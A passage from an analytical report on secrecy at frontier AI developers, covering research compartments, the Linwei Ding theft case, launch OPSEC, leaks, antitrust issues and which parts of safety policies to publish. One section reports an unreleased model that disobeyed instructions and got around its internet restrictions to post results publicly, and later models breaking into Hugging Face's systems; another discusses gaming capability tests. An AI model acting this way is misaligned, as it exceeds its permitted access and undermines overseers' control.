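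Dividing knowledge between groups also hides mistakes. Suppose the company measures progress with a mathematics test, and the data group deletes every copy of it from the training data. The post-training group then buys practice problems without knowing that the supplier took some of them from the same test. The model scores very well because it has memorised the answers, and neither group can see what went wrong, even though both did their jobs properly.

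Or the data group may start using better code in the same week that the main training group changes a setting. The model improves, the training group credits its setting, and the company keeps a useless change for its next, much larger run.

In an open team of 200, 19,900 pairs of people can discuss the work freely. In this arrangement only 6,600 can, which prevents two-thirds of the conversations in which someone might have spotted a problem. Software can replace a few of these conversations, but only if somebody thinks of the check first. For example, a program could compare the practice problems with the test and report only the number of matches, so that neither group sees the other's material. ISL5 makes spotting problems harder still because it allows nobody to belong to more than one top compartment, which would rule out the ten leaders if the developer gave all four groups that status.

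### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, stole technical information about its AI supercomputers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the material described Google's custom AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a specialised network card. Prosecutors presented evidence of more than 2,000 confidential pages. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing Reuters, gives a total of 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. As plain text, 105 pages would be about a third of a megabyte.

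The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* summarises the 2024 indictment's account of the alleged theft. From May 2022, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Apple Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Google's leak-detection software didn't catch this. Meanwhile, he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and he later founded his own. In December 2023, while he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work.

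According to the indictment, Google discovered the extent of the theft only after Ding resigned. It noticed a further upload in December 2023 and questioned him. He said he had wanted a record of his own work and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing, searched his past network activity and found a year of uploads.

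In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his theft would benefit the Chinese government, but he left the trade secret counts in place. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in that ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing on 1 September he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

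Ding received a day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and an order to repay more than $189,000. Mint puts his fine at $25,000, while Miller (2026) puts it at $2,500 in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him, according to Hess (2026) in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

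Ding's lawyers argued at trial that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors. The jury still convicted him, but if the lawyers were right about access, compartments could have reduced what he could take. He worked on software for Google's data centres and may not have needed detailed descriptions of its chips. ISL3's limits on copying text between applications directly address his method. Comparing badge scans with his laptop's location might also have exposed him sooner.

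The theft seems to have done him little good. His lawyers said at sentencing that his company was defunct, and the know-how was of little use without thousands of AI chips.

### Rivals' new hires and outside contractors

An engineer who takes only what they remember leaves no files as evidence, unlike Ding. RAND points out that former employees may not realise that something they know is proprietary. California, where several leading developers are based, also voids most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

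Lawsuits by xAI, now SpaceXAI, show how difficult these disputes can be. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models. The next month it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had hired two engineers and a senior finance executive to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI, finding that it alleged misconduct by the former employees but not by OpenAI itself. She allowed xAI to amend it.

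The distinction is fair to employees, since otherwise a company could treat every resignation as theft. But it gives a developer little protection against what former employees might tell new colleagues in casual conversation. The new employer can reduce the risk by telling recruits in writing to bring no files and by keeping them off closely related projects for a few months. The old employer can use exit interviews to explain what remains secret.

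Outside contractors who write practice problems or grade a model's answers may learn part of a training plan, because they can see which skills the developer wants to improve and what it considers a good answer. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, which supplied such work to Google, Meta and xAI, had kept project instructions in online documents, some marked confidential, that anyone with the link could open. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped users from publicly sharing documents from its systems.

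Outsiders could read those files without hacking, and the files covered several competing developers. A developer can limit this risk by giving each contractor only a narrow set of tasks, removing its own name from the instructions, and checking whether outsiders can open them. The contractor will then understand less about the purpose of the work and may do it worse.

### Is stricter secrecy worth the cost?

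If compartments slow a developer's research by 10 per cent, it loses a little over a month of progress each year. To preserve the developer's lead, strict secrecy has to delay rivals by more than that. Nobody has published a good measurement of the slowdown or of the delay to rivals. The people who described OpenAI's tents said that work had slowed, but not by how much. The developer also loses this time even if the theft it guards against never happens, which it may not. A developer worried about a dangerous method could reasonably accept the slowdown even if it lost ground commercially.

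Secrecy may also weaken criticism inside the company. A researcher who doubts that a model is safe needs to see how colleagues trained it, but a manager who dislikes her questions can refuse on the grounds that she has no need to know. RAND includes whistleblower protection from ISL2 upwards, which helps people report a problem they have already seen but doesn't help them find one. It would be better to give a few safety reviewers access to every compartment and let them, rather than the project's managers, decide what they need to read. Each reviewer could reveal the whole plan, but a developer that already trusts ten leaders with it should be able to add three reviewers.

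Recruitment is a harder problem. Leading researchers can choose among employers, and many want to publish, attend conferences and live in a city. High pay may persuade some to accept ISL3 or even parts of ISL4, but it is much less likely to persuade enough of them to live on site and give up foreign travel, especially when a nearby competitor requires neither.

Foreign-born staff would probably face the most suspicion. They have relatives and friends abroad, so rules on travel and relationships affect them more, even if a company applies the rules equally. Critics accused the China Initiative, a US Justice Department campaign against economic espionage, of casting suspicion on scientists of Chinese origin, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022, according to The Wire China. A scientist who feels unwelcome may leave for a rival or return to China, taking the knowledge the rules were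 meant to protect.

Nationality is a poor guide to who will steal, although supporters of strict vetting are right that states put pressure on their own citizens and on people with family within their reach. Ding had lived in the United States since 2010 and became a permanent resident in 2021. Many Google engineers fitted that description, but far fewer were uploading confidential files to a personal account, running an undeclared company and having someone else scan their badge. Monitoring everyone for that kind of behaviour is fairer than investigating people by origin, and would probably catch more thieves.

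Rivals may also discover an idea independently. If five competitors each have a 5 per cent chance of discovering it in any month, the first will find it after 4.4 months on average, however well the developer guards it. A product can also reveal the idea behind it. OpenAI restricted which employees could know about o1, but the preview it released in September 2024 showed that training a model to reason at length before answering worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later and published much of the method. R1 isn't a clear case of independent discovery, though, because of the copying allegations against DeepSeek.

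A frontier model depends on many ideas, however, so secrecy is more valuable than the case of a single idea suggests. If a rival has the same 5 per cent monthly chance of finding each of ten separate ideas, it will need nearly five years on average to find them all. Some of the ideas will be out of date by then, but the developer could have used the whole set in the meantime.

This favours ISL3 as a general standard for a frontier developer's research, with tighter compartments only for methods that outsiders can't infer from the product and are unlikely to find soon. A training technique that leaves no trace in the model's answers may need such a compartment for years. The idea behind o1 needed one only until launch, though the details of how OpenAI made it work may have needed one for longer.

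## Keeping release plans secret

A developer may guard a training method for years, but a release plan has to stay secret for only weeks or months. The developer makes most of the plan public at launch, when it announces the model, price and terms. Keeping the plan secret until then is still hard, because a launch involves salespeople, web designers, cloud providers and customers who have no access to the weights or the research.

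### Why timing is valuable

A rival that learns a launch date early can launch first, cut its prices, or make job offers to the engineers who are finishing the model, when their departure would do the most damage. Each response takes time, so the secret matters only while the rival still has enough time to respond. A rival that needs three weeks to get its own model ready can launch first if it learns the date five weeks ahead, but not if it learns two weeks ahead. A price cut takes perhaps a day, so the developer has to keep its own price secret almost until the announcement.

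States have other reasons to want to know the release date. Intelligence agencies keep some software flaws secret so they can exploit them later, and a model that is good at finding flaws will help defenders repair them. An agency that knows when defenders will get the model can estimate how long its flaws will stay useful, and may decide to use them before then. Other governments may want time to secure their own networks.

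### A method from the Vietnam War

Operational security (OPSEC) means finding and removing signs that an adversary could use to infer a plan. The American military developed it after noticing in 1966 that its bombing in Vietnam was doing less damage than expected. NSA's *PURPLE DRAGON* (1993), a partly declassified history, describes how a team called Purple Dragon followed each type of mission from planning to completion and looked at it as the enemy would.

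Air traffic control was one likely giveaway. B-52 bombers crossed several civilian control zones on their way to Vietnam, and international rules required a flight plan for each crossing. The controllers then broadcast a notice with the aircraft's altitude, route and times. In December 1966, two North Vietnamese stations warned of 34 per cent of B-52 strikes, on average eight and a half hours ahead. By April 1967, after commanders had adopted the team's recommendations, the stations warned of only 5 per cent, on average less than half an hour ahead. These figures cover only the two stations that the NSA had identified, so the enemy may have had other warnings.

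The team didn't try to hide everything. It left the refuelling aircraft's communication procedures unchanged because enemy radar could already see much of the fighter-bomber traffic over North Vietnam. Changing them would have complicated refuelling without giving the enemy much less warning.

A presidential directive later turned the method into five steps for government agencies. Interagency OPSEC Support Staff's *The National OPSEC Program* (1990) explains them, and the American military's doctrine, *Joint Publication 3-13.3* (2012), adds questions to ask when analysing threats, vulnerabilities and risks:

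1. Identify critical information, the specific facts an adversary needs in order to act against the plan.
2. Analyse threats: who the adversaries are, what they want, what they can collect and what they already know.
3. Find vulnerabilities, meaning signs that an adversary could collect and interpret in time to act.
4. Assess risk by comparing the cost of each countermeasure with the harm it would prevent.
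5. Apply the chosen countermeasures, watch how the adversary reacts, and repeat the process as things change.

The signs that reveal a plan are usually not secret themselves. The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff found that the easiest signs to collect came from support work such as administration, budgeting and logistics, which traditional security programmes often overlook.

### A launch six weeks away

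A hypothetical developer plans to launch a model in six weeks, priced 40 per cent below its current best one. Thirty approved organisations will have access to the model's full hacking abilities, and everyone else will get a restricted version.

The military doctrine opens its chapter on the process with Frederick the Great's warning that "if you try to hold everything, you hold nothing." The critical information here is the release date, the price and the names of the thirty organisations. The existence of a new model isn't critical, because every competitor assumes one is coming.

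The main commercial threat is a rival that could launch its own model in three weeks. A hostile state is more interested in the thirty names, since breaking into the least careful of those organisations might be the easiest way to use the unrestricted model. Under the doctrine, defenders also ask whether an adversary has affiliates who would share information. This question is awkward in the AI industry because one company can have ties to rival developers. Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral, and also hosts Anthropic's models.

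To find vulnerabilities, the developer lists what outsiders could see during the six weeks.

| Sign | Who can see it | What it suggests | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test model under a code name on a public comparison site | Anyone who uses the site | A new model is nearly finished, and roughly how good it is | Pay testers under contract, or keep test models on the site all year |
| Large booking of cloud chips to serve customers | The cloud provider's sales and capacity staff | The launch week and the expected demand | Book in stages, and limit who at the provider knows the purpose |
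| Partner briefings | Partners' staff and anyone they tell | The date, price and features | Brief late, give each partner only its own part, and vary the wording to trace leaks |
| Draft web pages and price lists | Anyone who finds the address | Nearly the whole plan | Keep drafts private by default and try to open them from outside |
| Job advertisements | Everyone | A new product or market | Describe the skills instead of the product, or advertise after launch |
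| Model name in a software update | Programmers who read the code | The name, and that launch is near | Scan each update for unreleased names |
| Retirement notice for an older model | Existing customers | When the replacement will be ready | Retire models on a fixed timetable |

Several weak signs can together be strong evidence of a launch. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a launch in the next six weeks, and each sign is three times as likely to appear before a launch as at other times. The odds start at 1 to 9. If the signs are independent, one sign raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25 per cent, two signs raise the chance to 50 per cent, and three raise it to 75 per cent. Removing one of the three would lower the rival's estimate from 75 to 50 per cent.

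Some remedies cost more than they save. Suppose launching second would cost the developer $20 million, and booking chips months early would cut the chance of a leak from 10 to 2 per cent. Booking early would then save $1.6 million on average. If the idle chips would cost $3 million, the developer should accept the risk. Checking the draft web pages might reduce the risk just as much and take only a few hours. The Interagency OPSEC Support Staff left such decisions to the manager responsible for the whole operation, who has to bear the cost of both the measure and a leak.

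A countermeasure can give the plan away. In the military doctrine's example, suddenly camouflaging a building suggests that something is about to happen there. Similarly, if the developer's engineers usually chat about their work online and all stop in the same week, competitors will notice. Keeping the same habits all year is safer, as is avoiding predictable launch dates, such as the week before an annual conference. The doctrine also permits deception, and armies have used false dates in wartime, but a company that gave false dates would mislead its own customers.

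The date needs the most protection in the first three weeks, while the rival still has time to launch first. The price and the thirty names need protection for longer. The developer should watch the rival throughout. If the rival suddenly schedules an event for the day before the launch, the date has probably leaked.

### The Claude Mythos exposure

An Anthropic launch announcement leaked in March 2026 through a draft web page. Fortune published the first press report, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026), on 26 March. Close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to Anthropic's blog were in a data store that anyone could search. Two security researchers, one at the company LayerX and one at the University of Cambridge, had found the material separately.

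Many of the files were old banners and images, but one was a draft launch post for Claude Mythos, with headings and a publication date. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model, which was larger, more capable and more expensive to run than its Opus models. Anthropic planned to give it first to organisations that could use it to strengthen their software against attack. The draft described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in hacking ability. Another file gave details of an invitation-only retreat where European chief executives would see unreleased Claude capabilities.

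The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) reports that the post had two versions, identical except that one used the name Mythos and the other Capybara. Anthropic was apparently still choosing between the names.

Anyone could read the files without breaking in, because Anthropic's publishing software made uploads public unless the user changed a setting. Anthropic blamed "human error" in configuring the software. It closed the file store after Fortune contacted it, then confirmed that it was testing a new model with early customers. A competitor could have found the files the same way and would have had no reason to report them.

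The leak involved no weights, and Anthropic had intended to publish a post of this kind anyway, but it lost control over the timing. Attackers and rivals learned that a much stronger model existed before most defenders could use it. The leak doesn't seem to have stopped the cautious release, since by April Anthropic had started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to look for flaws in critical software.

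Days after the Mythos exposure, Anthropic accidentally leaked the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). Anthropic's programme for protecting its weights had more than 100 security controls, but neither accident required anyone to get past them. A private-by-default setting would probably have prevented the Mythos exposure at almost no cost.

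### A model that posted its own results

An unreleased OpenAI model caused a different kind of leak in the spring of 2026. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes testing the model on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the competition's instructions were to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the competition's instructions and got around the restrictions on its internet access to post the results on GitHub.

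OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same task. OpenAI had revealed an algorithmic insight and lost control over when outsiders saw what its new model could do.

An egress limit wouldn't have stopped such a short post. OpenAI paused access to the model, added a monitor that reviews whole sessions instead of single actions, and then restored limited internal use. A developer should treat an AI system that can read its launch documents much like an employee with the same access. The system should get only the documents its task requires, and a person should approve anything before the system publishes it.

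### Who has to know before launch

A developer has to share some of its release plans with outsiders. Customers who build products on its models need to check that their software will work with the new one. Cloud providers need to have chips ready. Outside testers need the model itself, often for weeks, though they rarely need the price or the exact release date.

The risk of a leak depends on how many people know the release date and how long they know it. Suppose 500 outsiders each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the date in any week. If the developer tells them all six weeks ahead, the chance of at least one leak is 95 per cent. If it tells them only in the last week, the chance is 39 per cent, and even if the date leaks, the rival in the earlier example won't have time to launch first.

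Governments increasingly see models before the public does. According to aicentral, the US Commerce Department's AI testing institute has completed more than 40 evaluations of frontier models, many before release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants President Trump's executive order on AI to go further by requiring tests for the most serious risks. A government that learns of a release in advance may also order the developer to delay it.

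A company preparing to sell shares to the public may have to disclose some of its release plans. Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially for stock-market listings in the summer of 2026, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. A confidential filing keeps the documents from rivals for a while, but the company has to publish them before it sells any shares, and they must include the facts that would matter to an investor's decision. The company doesn't have to list every launch date, but it could well have to disclose a model that should bring in much of the next year's revenue, or one that a safety problem may delay.

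Once an AI developer is publicly listed, if it tells one shareholder about an unannounced launch that could affect its share price, it generally has to tell everyone, unless that shareholder has agreed to keep it confidential. Employees who buy shares because they know the launch date risk prosecution. The developer therefore has a legal as well as a commercial reason to keep a list of who knows.

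### Sharing plans in order to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on developers to slow the progress of their most capable models until safety research could catch up. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the essay's three steps. First, independent evaluators would get access to each company's systems much as employees do. Developers in democratic countries would then coordinate on limits. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before its developer continued. Finally, other countries would join, with inspections. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

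The second step would be hard to take without sharing plans. A developer that stops at an agreed limit wants to know that its rivals will stop too. To check, it needs to know how large their training runs are and when they intend to launch, which developers normally hide from each other.

American antitrust law makes it risky for competing AI companies to agree to slow down. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal whatever the motive, but they weigh the benefits and harms of a restriction that is part of a legitimate joint project. The law firm Holland & Knight therefore sees more legal risk in a joint promise to slow down than in joint safety research that lets each company set its own timetable. An existing law on cooperative research gives only partial protection.

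Lawyers disagree about how a court would view an agreement among the developers. Clubic quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the developers weakened their legal position by talking about slowing down, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output and that the law protects restrictions needed for legitimate cooperation.

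AI developers who agree to hold back capabilities until their protections improve could be found to have broken competition law. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars because, while working together on technology to reduce emissions, they agreed not to do better than the law required. The carmakers were holding back a protective technology, which AI developers would not be doing, but a court might not accept that difference. Official American guidelines on cooperation between competitors can't resolve the question because, according to aicentral, the government withdrew them in December 2024 and had issued no replacement after a public consultation that closed in May 2026.

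On 18 September, within a week of the essay, four consumers filed the first lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports their claim that it could harm paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint contains no leaked documents and relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports. It describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

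Amodei had written that some forms of coordination would need government support, such as a waiver of antitrust restrictions. Two days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company wouldn't wait for a waiver. The next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead as evidence of intent. That may not be enough to prove that the companies agreed to slow down, because rivals can each decide to do so independently for the same reason.

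AI companies have also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, a request that the Trump administration calls "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse. The critics have a point, because a broad exemption could let today's leaders set the pace for smaller competitors and discuss much more than safety. A narrow exemption would be easier to justify. It could allow companies to discuss test results and the size of training runs with a government official present, but not prices or launch dates.

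Using embedded evaluators is another way around the problem and, as Holland & Knight note, doesn't require competitors to coordinate. An evaluator who worked with several developers could confirm that each had passed its tests without revealing any developer's schedule to the others. But that evaluator would know more about the industry's plans than almost anyone else, and would be an obvious target for spies.

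### Warning the public about models in internal use

Keeping a launch date secret usually does the public little harm, but secrecy about a powerful model that a company already uses internally can do more, because the model can affect outsiders before it launches. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test, including one it had not released, had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

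OpenAI took much longer to disclose the GitHub incident, at least ten weeks by the calculation in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. During that time OpenAI announced the same model's success in mathematics without mentioning its misbehaviour. Entrants in the competition could see the post almost at once, so for most of those ten weeks OpenAI's silence no longer protected the technique and mainly kept the public from learning that the model had ignored its instructions.

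State laws require very little warning. California's SB 53 makes the largest developers report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months, but the reports go privately to a state office where a single adviser reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but companies objected. The law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices described in the reports. New York's law has nearly the same wording on internal use, and from 2028 Illinois will require audits of whether companies follow their own safety plans. Transformer quotes a policy expert who thinks the Hugging Face attack wouldn't have counted as a reportable incident under any of the three laws.

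Developers have some good reasons for silence. If a company announces that it has a much stronger model, thieves learn what to look for and rivals may hurry. If a model has found a way out of its restrictions, describing it early could help someone else repeat it. Companies may also look less hard for problems if every discovery brings bad publicity. OpenAI deserves some credit for withdrawing a useful model when no law required it to.

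These reasons justify leaving out technical details, and sometimes a short delay while staff repair the flaw, but not ten weeks of silence about an incident that has already had effects outside the company. A developer could tell the government within days, publish a brief account once it has contained the problem, and still keep its next launch date and prices secret.

Models that are exceptionally good at hacking create a harder conflict, because defenders can use the release date to prepare. A hospital, for example, needs staff available to install security fixes when such a model comes out. Early access for selected organisations helps, but a small hospital is unlikely to be selected. Two weeks' public notice would be a reasonable compromise for these models. In the invented launch, the rival would need three weeks to release its own model first, so the notice would come too late to help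 it.

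## Which parts of a safety policy to publish

A safety framework is a promise to people outside the company, so keeping all of it secret defeats its purpose. But publishing everything would also be a mistake, because the framework depends on test questions and filter settings that would help an attacker.

### Six parts of a framework

Anthropic's October 2024 policy, reproduced in AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, set one threshold, for example, at the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Staff tested models without their safety training, since a thief could remove it, and wrote up the results. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy then decided whether the model was far enough below the threshold. If Anthropic couldn't show that it was, the company would treat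 the model as having crossed the threshold and apply its ASL-3 safeguards.

The table divides an invented developer's policy on hacking in the same way.

| Part | Example | Who gains if it is public | Who gains if it is secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model can break into half of all well-protected company networks | Regulators, customers, rivals willing to match it | A developer that may want to move it |
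| Test | 50 simulated networks | Researchers who can find flaws in the method | Everyone who relies on the score, if only the exact networks are secret |
| Result | 20 of 50, rising by about one a month | Defenders, investors, rivals deciding whether to pause | A developer hiding its progress |
| Safeguard | Only vetted customers may use the hacking abilities | Customers, and rivals who could copy it | Hardly anyone |
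| Detail of the safeguard | The score at which a filter blocks a request | Outside testers | Everyone except attackers |
| Decision rule | At 25 of 50, training stops until the safeguard works | Staff, regulators, the public | Managers who want an exception |

The result is the hardest part to decide on, because it is useful both to people who need a warning and to rivals. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in its Astra model, a conclusion it had reached the night before. The announcement gave defenders almost four weeks' warning before the first customers received the model, but it also alerted competitors, so OpenAI gave up some of the secrecy around its launch.

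### The argument for withholding thresholds

A developer that wants to keep its thresholds secret could argue as follows:

1. Adversaries read whatever a developer publishes.
2. A rival that knows when a developer will stop can plan around the stop.
3. People who know the details of a test can train models to pass it.
4. Secrecy about thresholds therefore protects both the developer and the public.

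Adversaries read safety policies, but that only matters if they can use what they find. Knowing which phrases a company's filter misses might help someone make a biological weapon, but knowing that the company worries about such weapons doesn't.

The invented developer will stop training at a score of 25 out of 50. A rival that knows this threshold, the current score and how fast the score is rising can expect the pause in about five months and schedule a launch for it. It couldn't estimate the date from the threshold alone. The risk that rivals will plan around a pause is therefore a reason to be careful with results, but a much weaker reason to hide the threshold.

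The premise about tests is the strongest of the three. A developer passes a test for dangerous abilities by getting a low score, so it could train its model to fail on the 50 published networks while leaving it able to break into others. The remedy is to publish the method with a few examples and let an outside tester keep a second set of networks. If the model broke into 10 of 50 published networks but 35 of 50 secret ones of equal difficulty, chance could not plausibly explain the gap. Exact tests also go out of date, and Anthropic stopped specifying them in its policy in 2024, partly because its most accurate ones changed so often.

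The premises justify hiding test questions, filter settings and perhaps the latest score, but the conclusion is about hiding thresholds. The argument also leaves out that outsiders couldn't tell if the developer changed a secret threshold. If the stopping point of 25 were secret, the developer could score 26, raise the stopping point to 35 and carry on.

### What publication achieves

Publishing a commitment doesn't guarantee a company will keep it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced it. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety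 promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay published the same day by someone who had pushed for the change, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The writer accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. A critic replied in the essay's discussion on the forum LessWrong that if the policy depended on what other companies did, Anthropic could have said so directly. The critic is right that the change was large. But readers could see how large it was only because both versions were public, which also meant that Anthropic had to defend the change. If the commitment had been secret, Anthropic could have made the same change without explaining it.

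A published rule can also be too vague to test. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that the new text didn't specify how confident OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, which made it "not much of a commitment" in substance. A useful decision rule has to state the required level of confidence.

Strict thresholds also create an awkward incentive. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold under its old policy, because crossing one could have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. This incentive is most dangerous when the threshold is public and the result is secret, because the company gets credit for the promise and alone decides whether it applies.

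A recent case shows how outsiders can use the two together. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July, sets a threshold for automated research, which a model crosses if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In the autumn METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier, and thought help from AI was a large part of the reason, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

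METR's estimate doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The policy compares overall progress with the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic observed without much help from AI, whereas METR compared progress on one kind of task with the year before. But the two measures are similar enough for an outsider to ask Anthropic about the difference.

### Two developers and a clear lead

Rivals can't reciprocate a limit they don't know about. Suppose developers A and B are approaching a threshold where their models need three months of extra safety work. Each has decided to pause for that work only if its lead is large enough to keep it ahead afterwards. The table gives A's payoffs, with 4 as the best outcome. B's are the same with the names reversed.

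| A's choice | A has a clear lead | A and B are level, and B pauses | A and B are level, and B continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Continue | 3 | 3 | 1 |

If A has a clear lead, it can pause to make its model safer and still stay ahead. If A and B are level and only A pauses, B takes the market. If neither pauses, both end up with unsafe models and no advantage.

Suppose A is eight months ahead. A pauses if it can see B's progress, but has to guess if B hides it. If A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that it has a clear lead, and otherwise expects B to be level and to continue, pausing is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 on average and continuing is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8. A therefore continues, even though it has the lead it was waiting for. It would pause only if it put the chance of a clear lead above 50 per cent.

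Now suppose A and B are level and both know it. Since neither has a clear lead, both continue and get 1, although each would get 4 if they paused together. To get 4, they have to replace the rule about leads with a promise to pause if the other does. That requires published thresholds, because A can't offer to stop where B stops if B won't reveal where that is. If A thinks B is 70 per cent likely to keep the promise, A expects 2.8 from pausing and 2.4 from continuing, so A pauses.

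Disclosure can also do harm. Suppose A is level with B but wrongly believes it has a 60 per cent chance of a clear lead. A pauses, because pausing has the higher expected payoff (2.4 against 2.2). If B then publishes its progress, A learns that they are level and resumes training. Developers that publish their progress but not their thresholds could therefore speed up a close race.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

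Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 24 February, includes both kinds of rule, and Anthropic kept their wording in July. The rules apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated research.

Under the clause on leads, Anthropic must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only if it has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Clear evidence is a much higher standard than the 50 per cent in the thought experiment, so hidden progress matters even more. Anthropic concedes that in many cases it "will not have enough information to determine that the relevant scenario applies".

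The clause may rarely apply anyway. Dario Amodei wrote in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The reciprocal clause applies if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments for their safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed their protection, and "will delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". Because the clause requires evidence about all competitors, a single secretive company could release Anthropic from the commitment, even if that company were safe. If five competitors each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being both safe and open enough to show it, there would be a 33 per cent chance that all five were.

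Under a further clause, if a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. This gives developers a practical reason to publish their safeguards, because others need to know about a safeguard to copy it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without "comparable safeguards", as AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported. The company would first have to confirm that the risk had changed. It would also have to announce the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

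Those conditions are sensible, but OpenAI can compare safeguards only if it knows about them. A rival that protected its model well but kept the measures secret might look careless and give OpenAI a reason to relax its own safeguards. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and no replacement for the clause appears to have come out since.

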